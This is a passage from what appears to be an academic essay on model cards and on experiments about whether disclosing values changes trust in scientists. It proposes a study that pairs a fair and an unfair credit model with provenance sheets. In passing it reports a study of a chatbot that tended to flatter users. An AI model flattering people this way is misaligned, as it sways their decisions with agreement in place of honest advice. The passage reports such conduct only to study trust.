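- If a card reveals a serious fault, warranted distrust should make downloads fall. An increase across all 42 models would not show whether users had moved towards the better ones.

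About 43% of the models on the site had a card in October 2022, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This may be more because developers write cards for popular models than because cards attract downloads. Only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation, so most gave readers little basis for deciding how much to trust the model.

### When scientists state their values

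Philosophers of science have a related debate about whether scientists should tell the public which social or political values influenced their work. Some think they should, so that people can take those values into account. Others object that disclosure would reduce trust in scientists without changing the quality of the science.

Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested whether disclosing values changes trust in a scientist. They ran two online experiments in September 2015, with 494 and 482 American adults. Participants read about Dr Riley Spence, a fictional scientist studying the risks of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics whose safety is disputed. They then saw the last slide of a talk by Spence. On some slides, Spence said that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, while on others Spence stated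 no values. In the first experiment, Spence concluded either that BPA was harming people or that it wasn't. In the second, Spence called for either stronger or weaker regulation.

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults in October 2021. They used a standard questionnaire on whether an expert seems competent, honest and well-meaning. The table shows how each feature of the slide changed the average rating on scales from 1 to 7.

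| Feature of the slide | Elliott and colleagues, experiment 1 | Elliott and colleagues, experiment 2 | Hicks and Lobato |
|---|---|---|---|
| States economic growth as a priority | −0.89 | −1.05 | |
| States public health as a priority | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) | |
| States either value | | | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Finds harm, or calls for stronger regulation | +1.33 | +1.46 | +0.99 |

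In the original experiments, stating a value either lowered trust in Spence or left it unchanged, and didn't significantly raise it in any group of participants. The replication found no clear penalty, but its margin of error runs from about zero to a loss of 0.3 points, so a small penalty is still possible.

Elliott and colleagues also concluded that people were more forgiving of a scientist who shared their values, but the replication did not find this effect. When Hicks and Lobato reanalysed the original data with their own method, the shared-values effect was no longer significant, though the penalty for stating a value remained. One possible explanation they offer is that the public became used to scientists talking about public health during the COVID-19 pandemic.

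In both datasets, participants' ratings of Spence depended on which value Spence stated. In the replication, they rated Spence 0.6 points higher for stating public health than for stating economic growth, whichever they preferred themselves. The overall figure of −0.12 averages the two, so it probably hides a difference. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, compared with stating no value, stating economic growth lowered the rating by about 0.4 points and stating public health raised it by about 0.2. "No penalty" is therefore a fair summary of the average, but it would be bad advice for a scientist who cares most about growth.

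In *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal* (2023), Hicks suggests that people judge a stated value by whether it fits the purpose of the work. Most people expect research on chemical safety to protect health, so a scientist who states that aim is behaving properly. Hicks uses the same idea to explain a different experiment, in which Trump voters rated the editors of the journal *Nature* as much less informed after reading that it had endorsed Joe Biden, while Biden voters showed no similar loss of confidence. The explanation is plausible, but Hicks proposed it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

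### How far this carries over to a bank

Spence was an individual scientist with no stated employer, while a bank makes money from the model it describes. If Hicks is right, customers would react well to a bank that says it chose a metric to promote equal access to credit, and badly to one that admits it chose the metric to protect profits. A bank whose real motive was profit could therefore gain trust by lying about it.

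People also rated Spence much higher for finding harm than for finding none, even though the evidence was the same. Readers of a bank's disclosure may likewise pay more attention to whether the metric shows a pass or a fail than to why the bank chose it. They might even think better of a bank for reporting a failure, as people did of Spence for reporting a danger, but no study has tested this.

In Elliott and colleagues' first experiment, people who favoured public health trusted Spence 0.92 points less if Spence stated the same priority and then found that BPA was harmful. When Spence stated that priority but found no harm, trust did not fall significantly. Participants may have suspected that the stated priority had produced the conclusion. A bank that passes its own test could invite the same suspicion by saying, "We value equal access, and our model provides it." However, the groups compared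 had only 143 and 165 people, and the replication did not report a test of the pattern.

Other differences make any prediction uncertain. Spence's disclosure was a single bullet point, while a provenance sheet could explain the choice, describe the alternatives and record who objected. BPA is a less partisan subject than race or sex discrimination. Both samples were more liberal and better educated than the American public. People may also respond differently to values they attribute to an AI system. *I Don't Know* (2026) reports tentative evidence from some experiments that people's trust is more appropriate when an AI shows values like their own. Hicks and Lobato failed to find roughly the same effect for scientists.

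These experiments also could not measure warranted trust. Participants could not tell whether Spence was right, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the research, so the results do not show whether a rise or fall in the ratings was an improvement or a mistake.

### An experiment on a fair and an unfair model

To test whether a provenance sheet produces warranted trust, researchers would need to attach one to a model that deserves trust and one to a model that doesn't. An untested design proposed here uses two invented credit models with the same headline score. Each model approves 30% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants, and 40% of the applicants in each group would repay.

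| Per 100 applicants | Fair model: men | Fair model: women | Unfair model: men | Unfair model: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Would repay, refused | 16 | 16 | 16 | 28 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Would default, refused | 54 | 54 | 54 | 42 |

The fair model satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, which is possible because the base rates are equal. The unfair model satisfies only demographic parity. For women, it does no better than chance, approving 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default.

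Researchers would assign each participant at random to one of the models and one of four descriptions:

- the approval rates alone;
- the approval rates with several paragraphs of true but irrelevant detail, as in "Trust Junk";
- the approval rates with a provenance sheet that gives the repayment figures and the metric's limits, at the same length;
- the same sheet with some of its text replaced by a value disclosure, which states that the bank chose the metric to give women and men equal access to credit, and that a debt charity objected.

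The second description would show whether people respond to a sheet's content or only to its length. Everyone would make the same number of decisions, because the parole experiment showed that unequal numbers can produce misleading results.

Participants should have money at stake. Each could play a woman who would repay a loan, choose between this bank and another lender that approves 45% of such women, and earn a bonus if she gets the loan. The fair model approves 60% of these women and the unfair one 30%, so the right choice is the bank if it uses the fair model and the other lender if it uses the unfair one.

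Researchers should record this choice as well as a trust rating, because the two can differ. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed them. For the rating, researchers could choose a questionnaire that has been tested as in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which checked trust questionnaires with videos of AI behaving well or badly, including a chatbot that said the sky was brown.

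The main result would be the difference in trust between the two models, and how much the sheet widens it:

gain in warranted trust = (fair − unfair, with the sheet) − (fair − unfair, with the approval rates alone)

Suppose people who see only the approval rates rate their trust in both models at 4 out of 7. If the sheet raises both ratings to 5, the bank has reassured people without helping them tell the fair model from the unfair one, so the gain is zero. If the sheet raises the fair model's rating to 4.5 and lowers the unfair model's to 2.5, the gain is the 2-point gap between them. Average trust falls from 4 to 3.5 in the second case, so a study that measured only the average would wrongly count the sheet as a failure.

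If ratings vary about as much as they did in the replication, researchers would need roughly 200 people in each of the eight groups (1,600 in total) to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain, and many more to detect a smaller one.

The value disclosure needs a separate analysis because its wording is the same for both models and can't by itself help anyone tell them apart. But it might help readers notice that the bank's priority differs from their own. For example, a participant who worries mainly about debt should look more closely at the defaults after reading that the charity objected. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants about their priorities before showing them anything. Hicks and Lobato mistakenly left a similar question out of their survey and, when they asked it later, got answers from only 844 of their 988 participants.

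The sheets in this experiment are honest, but a bank's might not be. A follow-up could give some participants a sheet for the unfair model that omits the repayment figures but keeps the statement about equal access. If those participants trusted the unfair model as much as others trusted the fair one, sheets written by banks would need an outside check.
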